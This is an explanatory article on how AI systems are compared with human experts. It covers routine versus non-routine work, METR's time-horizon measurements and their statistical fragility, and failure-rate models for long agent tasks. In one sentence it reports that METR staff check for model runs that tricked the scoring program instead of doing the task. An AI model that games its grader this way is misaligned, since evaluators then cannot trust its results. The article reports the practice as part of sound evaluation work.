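# Where AI systems stand relative to human experts, from routine tasks to day-long non-routine work

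## What does it mean for an AI system to match a human expert?

To compare AI systems with human experts, researchers give both the same task and measure how each performs. They have done this for decades, at first with programs built for one purpose, such as playing chess. Most current comparisons test large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can write prose and computer code. Many test agents, which are language models with tools, such as a web browser, that let them work through a task of many steps without a person directing each one. Employers use the results to decide what work to give to AI, and forecasters use them to estimate how soon AI might do work that only specialists do today.

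Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, recounts that older tests compared specialised systems with the general population on things most people do without effort, such as naming the object in a photograph. Prominent recent tests compare general-purpose systems with experts. One of his older cases shows that the choice of person can change the result. In the ImageNet challenge, a contest in recognising objects in pictures, the best program of 2010 got 28.2 percent of the images wrong. Two people who did the same task got 5.1 percent and 12 percent wrong, the second partly for lack of practice. A program with an error rate of 8 percent would have beaten the second person and lost to the first.

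### Five things a comparison must fix

A claim that an AI system matches an expert is incomplete unless it specifies the task, the expert, the measure, the conditions and the judge.

Comparing an AI system with a human expert requires a more detailed description of the task than its name. "Drafting a contract", for example, covers both filling in a standard tenancy agreement and setting the terms of a merger, and a system may do the first well and the second badly.

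The expert could be an average professional, a specialist in exactly this kind of problem, an insider who has spent years on the project, or the best person in the world. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, pays contractors to attempt many of the tasks it gives the models. It uses their working times to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these contractors generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems but have much less context, meaning knowledge of a particular project or organisation, than professionals doing equivalent work in their daily jobs. For that reason, METR thinks its figures probably overstate the time an expert needs. *Review measuring AI ability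 to complete long software tasks*, a commentary on METR's method, gives the example of a task to speed up code on a graphics processor, which someone who already knew the code might finish sooner. METR's human baseline is therefore closer to a capable newcomer than to an insider. Whether a task counts as expert work also depends on the occupation. Autor and Thompson (2026) point out in *Beyond Job Displacement* that proofreading is inexpert work for a professor and expert work for an editorial assistant.

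An AI system can match a human expert in quality, reliability, speed or cost. Quality means how good the typical result is, and reliability means how rarely a result is unacceptable to the user. A system can be better than an expert on one of these two and much worse on the other.

The conditions of a comparison include the tools, the context and the number of attempts. An AI model works inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, and changing the harness can change the score. A system that succeeds on 30 percent of single tries has about an 83 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once in five tries, if the tries are independent. They seldom are, because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes, so the true figure is usually lower. The extra tries help only a person who can tell which one succeeded.

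Human baselines also differ in the conditions they assume. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a separate analysis of AI performance on machine-learning tasks, warns that its human baseline (the performance or working time of people on the same task) is not directly comparable with METR's. METR's contractors had about five years' experience on average and could use AI assistance on one group of tasks. The WeirdML baseline assumes a median AI researcher working without AI, and its times are a language model's estimates rather than measurements. AI assistance shortens the human time, which makes the same model look weaker.

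The judge of whether an AI system matches an expert might be a program, a fellow professional who does not know which piece of work came from a machine, or the client who has to use the result. These judges can disagree, since code that passes a program's tests may still be code that a colleague would not want to maintain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that people may disagree about whether someone has done a task well, and that AI systems are hard to score on longer work partly because nobody is very good at scoring human workers on it either.

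### One test, four verdicts

An invented case shows what happens when a reader overlooks these choices. A property company has both its paralegals and an AI system write one-page summaries of the same 100 commercial leases. Each summary lists the rent, the repair duties and the break date, when the tenant may end the lease early. A senior lawyer marks all 200 summaries out of 100 without knowing their source. The paralegals average 82, and their weakest summary gets 65 for leaving out several minor clauses. The AI system averages 88. Ninety-five of its summaries score 92, and the other five score 12 because they give a wrong break date in tidy, confident prose. Each summary takes a paralegal an hour and costs $40, compared with $1 for the AI system.

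The head of innovation compares the averages and reports that the system is better than the staff. The company's insurer compares the lowest scores, 12 for the system and 65 for the staff, and concludes that the system is worse. The finance director sees that a summary costs $1 from the system and $40 from the staff. The lawyer who has to send the summaries to clients says she cannot use them without checking, because the five bad ones look just like the rest. If a wrong break date costs a client $20,000 in rent, the expected loss from an unchecked summary is $1,000, far more than the $39 saved.

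All four are right about the same test. Checking adds to the finance director's sum, because going back to the lease takes someone half an hour and costs $20, and rewriting the five failures adds an average of $2 per lease. The total is $23, still well below $40, provided that the checker catches every error. The five failures would have passed if the judge had been a program that only looked for a date in the date field. Against the lawyer who negotiated the leases, 88 might have lost.

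Agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

### Routine and non-routine tasks

Of the five choices, the task most needs defined terms, and the usual first distinction is between routine and non-routine tasks. This distinction comes from labour economics. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) wanted to explain why demand for college-educated workers had risen as computers spread. They started from the fact that, like the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from punched cards, a computer carries out stored instructions that specify in advance what to do in each contingency. They called a task routine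 if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. Record-keeping, calculation and monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line all met the definition.

A task was non-routine if nobody understood its rules well enough to write them as code. The economists drew on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who had observed that "we can know more than we can tell". This distinction has little to do with how hard people find a task. Calculation counted as routine, although many adults find it hard, while driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal cheque counted as non-routine, along with medical diagnosis, legal writing and managing other people.

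That definition suited machines that needed a programmer to spell everything out. Autor and Thompson write that modern AI learns inductively, from examples, so it is no longer limited by the need for explicit rules. Autor (2024), in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, had already described AI as able to combine information and rules with acquired experience to support decisions.

Discussions of AI now mostly use "routine" and "non-routine" to describe the worker's situation instead. A task is routine if a competent worker knows the method and the standard of success before starting. In a non-routine task, the worker must decide what to do or what would count as doing it well. Reading the cheque becomes routine in this sense, because the bank clerk knows what to do with it. Legal writing can be routine, as when a property lawyer fills in a standard lease, or non-routine, as when a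 lawyer devises an argument that no court has heard. The 2003 definition made it true almost by definition that computers could do routine tasks. Under the newer one, only testing can show whether AI systems do better on routine work than on non-routine work, and the question is still open.

### Routineness, length and verifiability

Length and verifiability are easily confused with routineness. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, and a day-scale task takes roughly one to a few working days. A task is verifiable if someone, often with the help of a program, can check its result quickly and reliably. Everyday work includes tasks with nearly every combination of these three properties.

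| Kind of task | Time for a skilled person | Checking | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Minutes | Quick | Adding up the day's receipts when the till keeps its own total |
| Routine | An hour | Slow | Summarising a lease, since the checker must return to the lease |
| Routine | Three days | Quick | Entering a year of paper invoices whose total must agree with the bank statement |
| Routine | Two weeks | Slow | Translating a long equipment manual |
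| Non-routine | Ten minutes | Quick | Working out how to get a sofa up a narrow staircase |
| Non-routine | Ten minutes | Slow | Answering an angry letter from an old customer |
| Non-routine | Two days | Quick | Building a school timetable in which no teacher or room has two classes at once |
| Non-routine | A week or more | Slow | Choosing where to open a second shop |

How long a task takes does not show how much judgement it needs. Processing invoices for three days calls for no decision that did not come up in the first ten minutes, and the difficulty is avoiding mistakes. Answering a customer's angry letter takes ten minutes but may draw on twenty years of knowing them, and the writer may never learn whether a different reply would have kept the customer.

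Verifiability affects both how developers train AI systems and how researchers test them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, attributes gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful results. In both fields, results can be checked automatically. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Lee notes that most AI tests also consist of tasks that are well-defined, self-contained and easily verified. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentator's critique of forecasts built on such tests, calls this a selection bias away from the messiness of real work.

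Training has tended to work best on the tasks that are easiest to score. Lee describes a task from METR's collection in which a program that tests trading strategies must be made faster without losing any of its functions. This takes human programmers about eight hours. Deciding which of a company's products to drop could take just as long, but no program can score the answer. Success on the first task is therefore weak evidence about the second, even though both take a day.

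### A task is not a job

Most jobs combine several of these kinds of work. Autor and Thompson treat every job as a bundle of tasks: a radiologist reads X-rays but also consults with patients, coordinates with other physicians and manages staff, and a plumber fixes pipes but also diagnoses problems, estimates costs and explains things to customers. A system that matched radiologists at reading X-rays would match them on only one part of their job.

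Someone also has to choose the tasks. In a test, the designer has already done this and has usually written down what a good result would look like, so much of the non-routine work is over before the person or the machine begins. This is rarely true in workplaces, where Lee observes that tasks often connect to other tasks and involve other people, that it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and that goals may shift along the way. Human experts are also accountable for their results. A paralegal who gets a break date wrong has to answer to her employer, and the company has to answer to its client. Software bears no such liability, so whoever accepts its summary takes on the responsibility and has a reason to spend time checking it.

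Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, complains that the public tends to see rising test scores as a sign that agents are about to take everyone's job. His research group at Princeton studies the factors beyond capability that determine whether an organisation can use a system.

A machine can take over much of a job without doing everything the worker does, so a job is not safe just because some part of it resists automation. Autor and colleagues gave the example of the cash machine, which took over many of a bank teller's functions although it could neither verify a signature nor make polite conversation. The effect on workers depends on which tasks are automated. Autor and Thompson compare two clerical occupations that seemed likely to disappear 40 years ago. Accounting clerks' wages have since risen by 39 percent while their employment has fallen by 32 percent. Inventory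 clerks' wages have fallen by 13 percent while their employment has grown by 175 percent. They argue that software removed the simpler tasks from accounting clerks' work and the more expert tasks from inventory clerks' work, so fewer people now qualify as accounting clerks and more qualify as inventory clerks.

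## How does task length measure what an AI system can do?

A test on lease summaries shows only how well a system summarizes leases. To follow AI systems over several years, researchers need one scale that covers very different tasks and systems, and ordinary tests don't provide it. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a commentary on METR's research, explains that AI systems reach nearly full marks on a test soon after researchers publish it. Somebody then writes a harder test, and nobody can compare the new scores with the old. The language model GPT-2, from 2019, could barely produce a coherent paragraph. By early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was writing complex programs in one go. No existing test was both easy enough to measure GPT-2's abilities and hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

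In March 2025 METR proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. An hour-long task ranks as harder than a one-minute task, whatever the two are about. A model's score on this scale is called its time horizon.

### From timed tasks to a curve

The method starts with a task suite, a fixed set of tasks that both people and models attempt. For most of 2026 METR used a suite of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are single steps in a programmer's work that take 1 to 30 seconds. Another 157 come from a larger collection called HCAST, and the last five from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems that most experts can make progress on in eight hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

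METR counts work as a single task only if it cannot easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical task of several hours is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals another fault, so the later steps make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

METR then times its contractors on the tasks. Each task typically had about four attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, multiplying the *n* times together and taking the *n*th root. If one programmer takes 30 minutes and another takes 120, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, whereas the ordinary average is 75. The geometric mean suits working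 times because they tend to differ between people by a multiple rather than a fixed number of minutes, and it keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

Next, each model attempts the same tasks inside a harness, without human help and within a limit on time and text. METR runs each model six to eight times on every task, and the scoring program marks each run as a pass or a failure. Staff also look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work. The time the model takes is not part of the calculation. On tasks they can do, agents are usually several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer steps, so a model with a two-hour horizon may have worked for much less than two hours.

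By this point METR has well over a thousand passes and failures for a model. The success rate generally falls as human time grows, but unevenly, since a model may fail some half-hour tasks but complete some three-hour ones. METR therefore fits a smooth, S-shaped logistic curve to the success rate against the logarithm of human time. On a logarithmic scale, the step from one minute to two is as large as the step from one hour to two, which helps when tasks range from a second to more than 20 hours. METR chooses the curve that makes the observed passes and failures most probable. It also gives each task less weight if the suite contains many similar ones, so 16 related tasks together count as much as four unrelated ones.

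The 50% time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50 percent, and the 80% horizon is the time at which it crosses 80 percent. Neither gives a model's chance of success on a particular task. METR found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole data set. If a task's human time determined a model's chance of success and each run were independent, about 60 percent of model-task pairs should show all passes or all failures. The actual share was 83 percent. Given a particular two-hour task, such a model will often either consistently succeed or consistently fail, and the task's length does not show which.

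### Reading the horizons off the curve

METR's curve has a short formula:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *p(t)* is the model's chance of success, *h* is its 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero, exp(0) is 1, and the chance of success is one half. Every doubling of *t* divides the odds of success by exp(*b*).

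The 80% horizon follows from the same formula. A success rate of 0.8 means odds of four to one, so b(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.386. Solving for *t* gives

80% horizon = h × 2^(−ln 4 / b)

For any other success rate *p*, the odds p/(1 − p) replace the 4. METR uses natural logarithms throughout the formula, so its slopes are about 1.44 times the *b* used here, but the horizons are the same.

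Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, shows how the numbers work. On METR's original suite its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. The ratio between them is 10.7, which is 3.42 doublings, so *b* is 1.386 / 3.42, or about 0.41. Since exp(0.41) is about 1.5, each doubling of task length cuts the model's odds of success by a third. Those two published horizons fix the whole curve:

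| Success rate on the curve | Human time of the task |
|---|---|
| 99% | 7 seconds |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 20% | 52 hours |

The top row looks absurd and should not be taken as a measurement. METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and short tasks are hard to design and to time people on. A few faulty tasks could also change the result completely, because in a hundred runs on easy tasks, one failure is the difference between 99 and 98 percent.

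The shape of the curve is also a problem. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. The fitting program can account for those failures only by making the whole curve shallower, which pushes the 99% point towards zero. A model that fails one trivial task in fifty has no 99% horizon. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a set of mathematical programming problems, calls the logistic curve a convenient form that does not describe how a model's reasoning breaks down. It also tries a curve in which success decays exponentially with human time, and the two curves rank the models in nearly the same order. They would give very different horizons at high success rates. An exponential curve through Opus 4.5's 50% point would put the 99% point at about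 four minutes, more than 30 times as long as the logistic curve does, and the 80% point at 93 minutes, compared with METR's 27.

The 20% row has a similar problem, since even METR's larger 2026 suite has no task longer than 30 hours. The curve is best supported in the middle, where there are both successes and failures to fit, which is one reason METR leads with the 50% figure. That figure is of little help to a user who needs work to be right nearly every time.

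### From the 2025 paper to Time Horizon 1.1

METR's original data set, published in March 2025, covered models from GPT-2 onwards. The 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR compared several trend lines and found that steady doubling fitted the data much better than a straight line. METR's task suite, called TH1, had 170 tasks, but only 14 took people eight hours or more, and models were soon doing well on many of the rest.

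In January 2026, METR replaced the earlier version with Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). It added 73 tasks, removed 15, and revised the wording or the human time of 53 others, often because a task was confusing or easy to cheat on. The new version has 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. METR also changed the software it used to run the tests, but this accounted for little of the change in the results.

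| Model | 50% horizon on TH1, minutes (95% interval) | 50% horizon on TH1.1, minutes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The models were the same in both columns. GPT-5's estimate rose 55 percent and GPT-4's fell 35 percent because METR changed the set of tasks. All the new estimates lie within the old intervals, but those for older models fell and those for newer models rose, which made progress look faster. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024.

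A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 131 days grows sevenfold and one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold. Anyone who quotes a doubling time therefore has to state the task suite and starting year. METR regards TH1.1 as the better suite but thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. It chose tasks without a strict rule that could have kept the two suites comparable.

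METR found a mistake in its calculation soon afterwards. Until 3 March 2026, the fitting program contained a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Most of a strong model's results are successes on tasks shorter than its horizon, so a shallower curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons. The figures in the table predate the correction.

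### Running out of hard tasks

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes them. A suite of tasks labeled with human completion times saturates too, but the first sign is a wide interval around a model's estimated horizon rather than perfect scores. METR can set an upper limit on that horizon only if the model fails some long tasks. Lee explains that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence for an upper limit on its horizon.

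After the March correction, METR put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is about the same as the central estimate for Opus 4.5, and the upper end is longer than a working week. Cotra, who works at METR, says she does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

METR calculates such intervals by drawing task families, tasks and attempts at random from its own data, refitting the curve, and repeating this many times to see how much the estimated horizon varies. If only a few failures on long tasks limit the horizon, a draw that omits several of them produces a much longer one. The interval therefore mainly reflects how much the result depends on which tasks are in the suite, so more runs on the same tasks would hardly narrow it.

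The long tasks added in TH1.1 brought the upper limit for Opus 4.5 down from 4.4 times its central estimate to 2.3 times, but for Opus 4.6 the upper limit was back at 5.5 times. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. That figure is a lower bound, consistent with a horizon of 17 hours or 100, so it cannot show how far Mythos Preview had moved beyond Opus 4.6.

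METR turned to a second-generation suite, TH2, in its update of 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluate public models on work relevant to AI research, and in the rest of the title they describe these capabilities as getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news article based on reporting by The Information, says the updated suite includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set. He gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months and says recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, though they still fall short of people on work that calls for judgement.

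The working-week figure is a journalist's rounding of another outlet's report, so it is too imprecise to compare with an estimate such as 11 hours 59 minutes. Any calculation would need METR's own value and interval. The doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, would multiply the time horizon by ten in a year. That doubling time falls between the 89 and 131 days that METR calculated from TH1.1 using different starting years, so on its own it is not evidence that progress has sped up or slowed down since January.

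### How far the analysis moves the answer

When a model's time horizon is near the length of the longest tasks in a suite, analysis choices that look like technical details can change the estimate by hours. METR tested this in March 2026 by redoing its analysis in many ways, mostly using Opus 4.6 as the example because its horizon was closest to that limit.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon |
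|---|---|---|
| Other reasonable curve shapes, recent models | Down by up to 35% | Up by up to 100% |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private, Opus 4.6 | Down by 40%, to 7 h 11 min | Down for most recent models |
| No human time above 8 hours, recent models | Down by 10–15% | Smaller change |
| Correction for errors in human times, Opus 4.6 | Down by roughly 25–40% | Perhaps up by about 20% |

A model's headline score, the 50% horizon, can fall when the model becomes more reliable on short tasks but no better on long ones. METR showed this by taking the real results of Opus 4.6 and changing every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because without those failures the fitted curve was steeper and crossed the 50% line at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

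The private-task result depends on very few problems. Opus 4.6 scored 86 to 100 percent on four public RE-Bench tasks where Opus 4.5 had scored 0 to 50 percent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at making programs run better, which is what RE-Bench mostly tests, and leaving those tasks out shortens its time horizon by nearly five hours.

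The human times also contain errors. METR estimates that 80 percent of single human attempts fall within about three times the true length of a task, in either direction, and that 80 percent of expert estimates fall within four times. The times for the longest tasks in the suite are probably too high, because tasks whose lengths were overestimated are more likely to rank among the longest. This exaggerates the horizons of the strongest models. METR is very unsure how much to subtract, and for the best models it cannot rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

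By contrast, taking failed human attempts into account raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent, according to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the discussion site LessWrong. METR's average leaves out people who gave up or got the task wrong, so a task that most people fail can look as short as the few successful attempts. The reanalysis also found that if all the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3.

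The doubling time is much less sensitive, changing by less than 10 percent in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. If all the human times were twice as long as they should be, the horizons of GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 would both be doubled, and the number of doublings between them would stay the same. The trend would change only if the error grew or shrank with task length. That could happen if METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data. Changing the tasks also has a larger effect than retiming them, as the drop from 165 to 131 days shows. METR likewise considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and most of the other analyses it tried gave results inside its published intervals. This is somewhat reassuring about the analysis, but an interval from 5 to 66 hours is very wide.

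### What a tenfold gain means

METR fits its curve on the assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI models by the same amount. If that is true, a tenfold gain in horizon is the same improvement whether the horizon grows from one minute to ten or from one hour to ten. On a curve with the slope fitted to Opus 4.5, that gain would multiply a model's odds of success on any given task by nearly four.

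Nguyen and Fithian checked the assumption in October 2026 with METR's 228 tasks and the results of 26 models. They used item response theory, which exam boards use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates from which questions each candidate gets right. In METR's formula, difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve fitted to the data.

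The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In METR's suite, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is therefore, on average, barely harder for an AI model than one that takes 3 minutes. A model needs only a little more ability to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30, and much more to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both gains are tenfold and cover the same distance on METR's chart. The rise from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 passes through most of the flat stretch, so part of that 17-fold gain took less added ability than the same multiple would at longer horizons.

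Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the bend was real by repeatedly fitting their curves to about four-fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the rest. Both versions of their method predicted better than the straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures. The advantage came largely from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of these models' new horizon estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For most individual models the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and for the strongest models the old and new curves are nearly the same.

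The 50% horizons of recent models lie hours above the range where difficulty barely changes with task length, so the finding changes them little. An 80% horizon can still fall inside that range, as Opus 4.5's does at 27 minutes. There, a small change in the success rate moves the horizon a long way, so the difference between an 80% horizon of 10 minutes and one of 25 may mean very little.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their method also gives each model an ability score that does not depend on human time, and after rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore be a better measure of how ability has grown than of how long a task each model can complete. The ranking of the models and their steady improvement still hold in the reanalysis, but the claim that a particular older model could do ten-minute tasks half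 the time is weaker than it looked.

The line may not stay straight beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest older tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could level off again or rise suddenly among longer tasks, and that a check that assumes a straight line would not reveal either change. If two-week tasks are barely harder for AI models than two-day tasks, a small improvement could extend a model's horizon from days to weeks. If they are much harder, horizons could stall for a year even as the models keep improving.

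## Does length itself make a task hard for AI systems?

AI models fail more often on METR's tasks that take humans longer. One explanation is that longer tasks have more steps, and each step is another chance to go wrong. But long tasks may also contain harder steps, or an agent's early mistakes may make its later work harder. The cause matters because a user can divide a task that is merely long and check each piece, but dividing a task doesn't help with a step the agent cannot do.

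### A constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned the idea of accumulating chances to fail into a formula. He supposed that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of human working time, however far it has got. Its chance of finishing then falls in the way a radioactive sample decays:

p = 2^(−t/h)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, which in this model is a half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

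The formula has only one adjustable number for each agent, so the 50% horizon determines all the others. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

0.8 = 2^(−t/h), so t/h = −log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.322

The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

METR's measurements can be used to test the constant-failure-rate model, which predicts that a system's 80% horizon will be 0.322 times its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest system in the data Ord used, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough to 0.322, given the noise. The ratio is lower for some later systems, at about an eleventh for Claude Opus 4.5 and about a fifth for Claude Mythos Preview, although the second figure is loose because METR gives only a lower bound for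 Mythos Preview's 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's method, had already reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. All these ratios are below 0.322, so the systems fail short tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict from their 50% horizons.

### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

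The mismatch would arise if tasks of equal length differed greatly in difficulty. Suppose that at every length, half the tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. Each task has a constant failure rate, as in Ord's model. Over the whole set, the agent's success rate is 80 percent at 21 minutes and 50 percent at 1 hour 51 minutes, so the two lengths have a ratio of about 1 to 5. Doubling the longer length lowers the success rate only to 43 percent, whereas a single failure rate for all tasks would lower it to 25 percent. The drop is smaller because the agent is already failing nearly all the hard tasks by then but still completes most of the easy ones.

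Kwa and colleagues note that METR's tasks differ widely even at the same length. This is consistent with how models tend to pass a given task on every run or on none.

Another possibility is that the failure rate falls while the agent works, perhaps because an agent that has understood the problem seldom fails later. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, adopted this view in February 2026 and withdrew his constant rate. He had seen a reanalysis of METR's data that used a more flexible curve, equivalent to

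p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When *k* is 1, this is the original formula. The failure rate falls during the task if *k* is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. The estimates for AI models were all below 1 and mostly near 0.6, which would make the 80% horizon about 0.15 of the 50% horizon. That is much closer to the measured ratios. Ord was still puzzled by Opus 4.5, whose *k* was similar to other models' even though the gap between its horizons was unusually wide.

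For human workers *k* was about 0.37, which would mean that their failure rate falls faster during a task than the models' does. In METR's data, people completed about half of the tasks at 1.5 hours and more than 20 percent at 12 hours. With a constant failure rate, they would have completed less than 1 percent at 12 hours. (Ord's 2025 essay gives 6.25 percent, which does not follow from his formula.) But the human curve combines people of different ability, and the more able ones account for more of the successes on long tasks, so the curve could flatten even if no individual became more reliable during a task.

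Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of success rate against task length cannot separate these explanations. If METR's logistic curve puts a model's 80% horizon below a quarter of its 50% horizon, as it does for Opus 4.5, the same curve can result from a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises during a task, given the right mix of easy and hard tasks.

Repeated runs of the same tasks help show how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent passes half its attempts at two-hour tasks. If it had a 50% chance on every task, it would pass both of two attempts on a quarter of them. If it always passed half the tasks and always failed the rest, it would pass both attempts on half of them. The closer the actual share is to half, the more the tasks differ. Zhao uses this share to estimate how much is left for the failure rate within a task to explain.

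None of Zhao's main analyses of METR's data showed a falling failure rate. For the five strongest models in the original release, comparing runs from different sessions suggested that the rate rose. Results from the newer release, TH1.1, were less consistent. The same comparison showed a rise for three of the five strong models that could be tested, but none of ten models showed one when Zhao used all pairs of runs and included only tasks with measured human times.

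The evidence for a rising failure rate is weak. It treats a 30-minute task as equivalent to the first 30 minutes of a longer one, which METR's data cannot confirm. The work is also a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the derivation and drafting, though Zhao reports checking the results personally. The argument about the curve is stronger because it needs no data. METR's curves rule out a single failure rate for all tasks, but they do not show that agents become more reliable as they work through a task.

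### Comparing a long task with its parts

A more direct test is to have an agent do the same work in pieces and as a whole. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for this. The tester divides a long task into stages, each with its own pass mark, and starts the agent on each stage from a correct version of the earlier work. Multiplying the stages' success rates predicts how often the agent should complete the whole task.

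Their example is a coding agent that has to make four repairs and succeeds at each one 80 percent of the time. It should complete all four in 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, of attempts. A result near 41 percent would mean that the chances of failure had simply accumulated. If the agent managed only 10 percent, something about doing the repairs in sequence would be making them harder. Peng and colleagues call the difference the horizon residual:

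horizon residual = ln(expected success / observed success) = ln(0.41 / 0.10) ≈ 1.41

A residual of zero means the agent's performance on the stages fully accounts for its performance on the whole task. A negative residual means the agent did better than predicted, for instance because it noticed and corrected its own errors. The calculation assumes the agent must pass every stage along a single path. If the agent can choose another route or return to a failed stage, the tester needs a more complicated prediction.

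Peng and colleagues ran no experiment for their position paper, but they report relevant results from others. The clearest comes from ChainSWE, a test with 304 software bugs from 54 projects, arranged in 100 chains. Agents fixed 58.9 percent of the bugs when they started each fix from correct code, but 36.5 percent when they had to build on their own earlier changes. These are averages per bug, so they do not fall merely because a chain contains more bugs. In one setting, 318 of the 663 failures later in a chain were on bugs that the same systems could fix from correct code.

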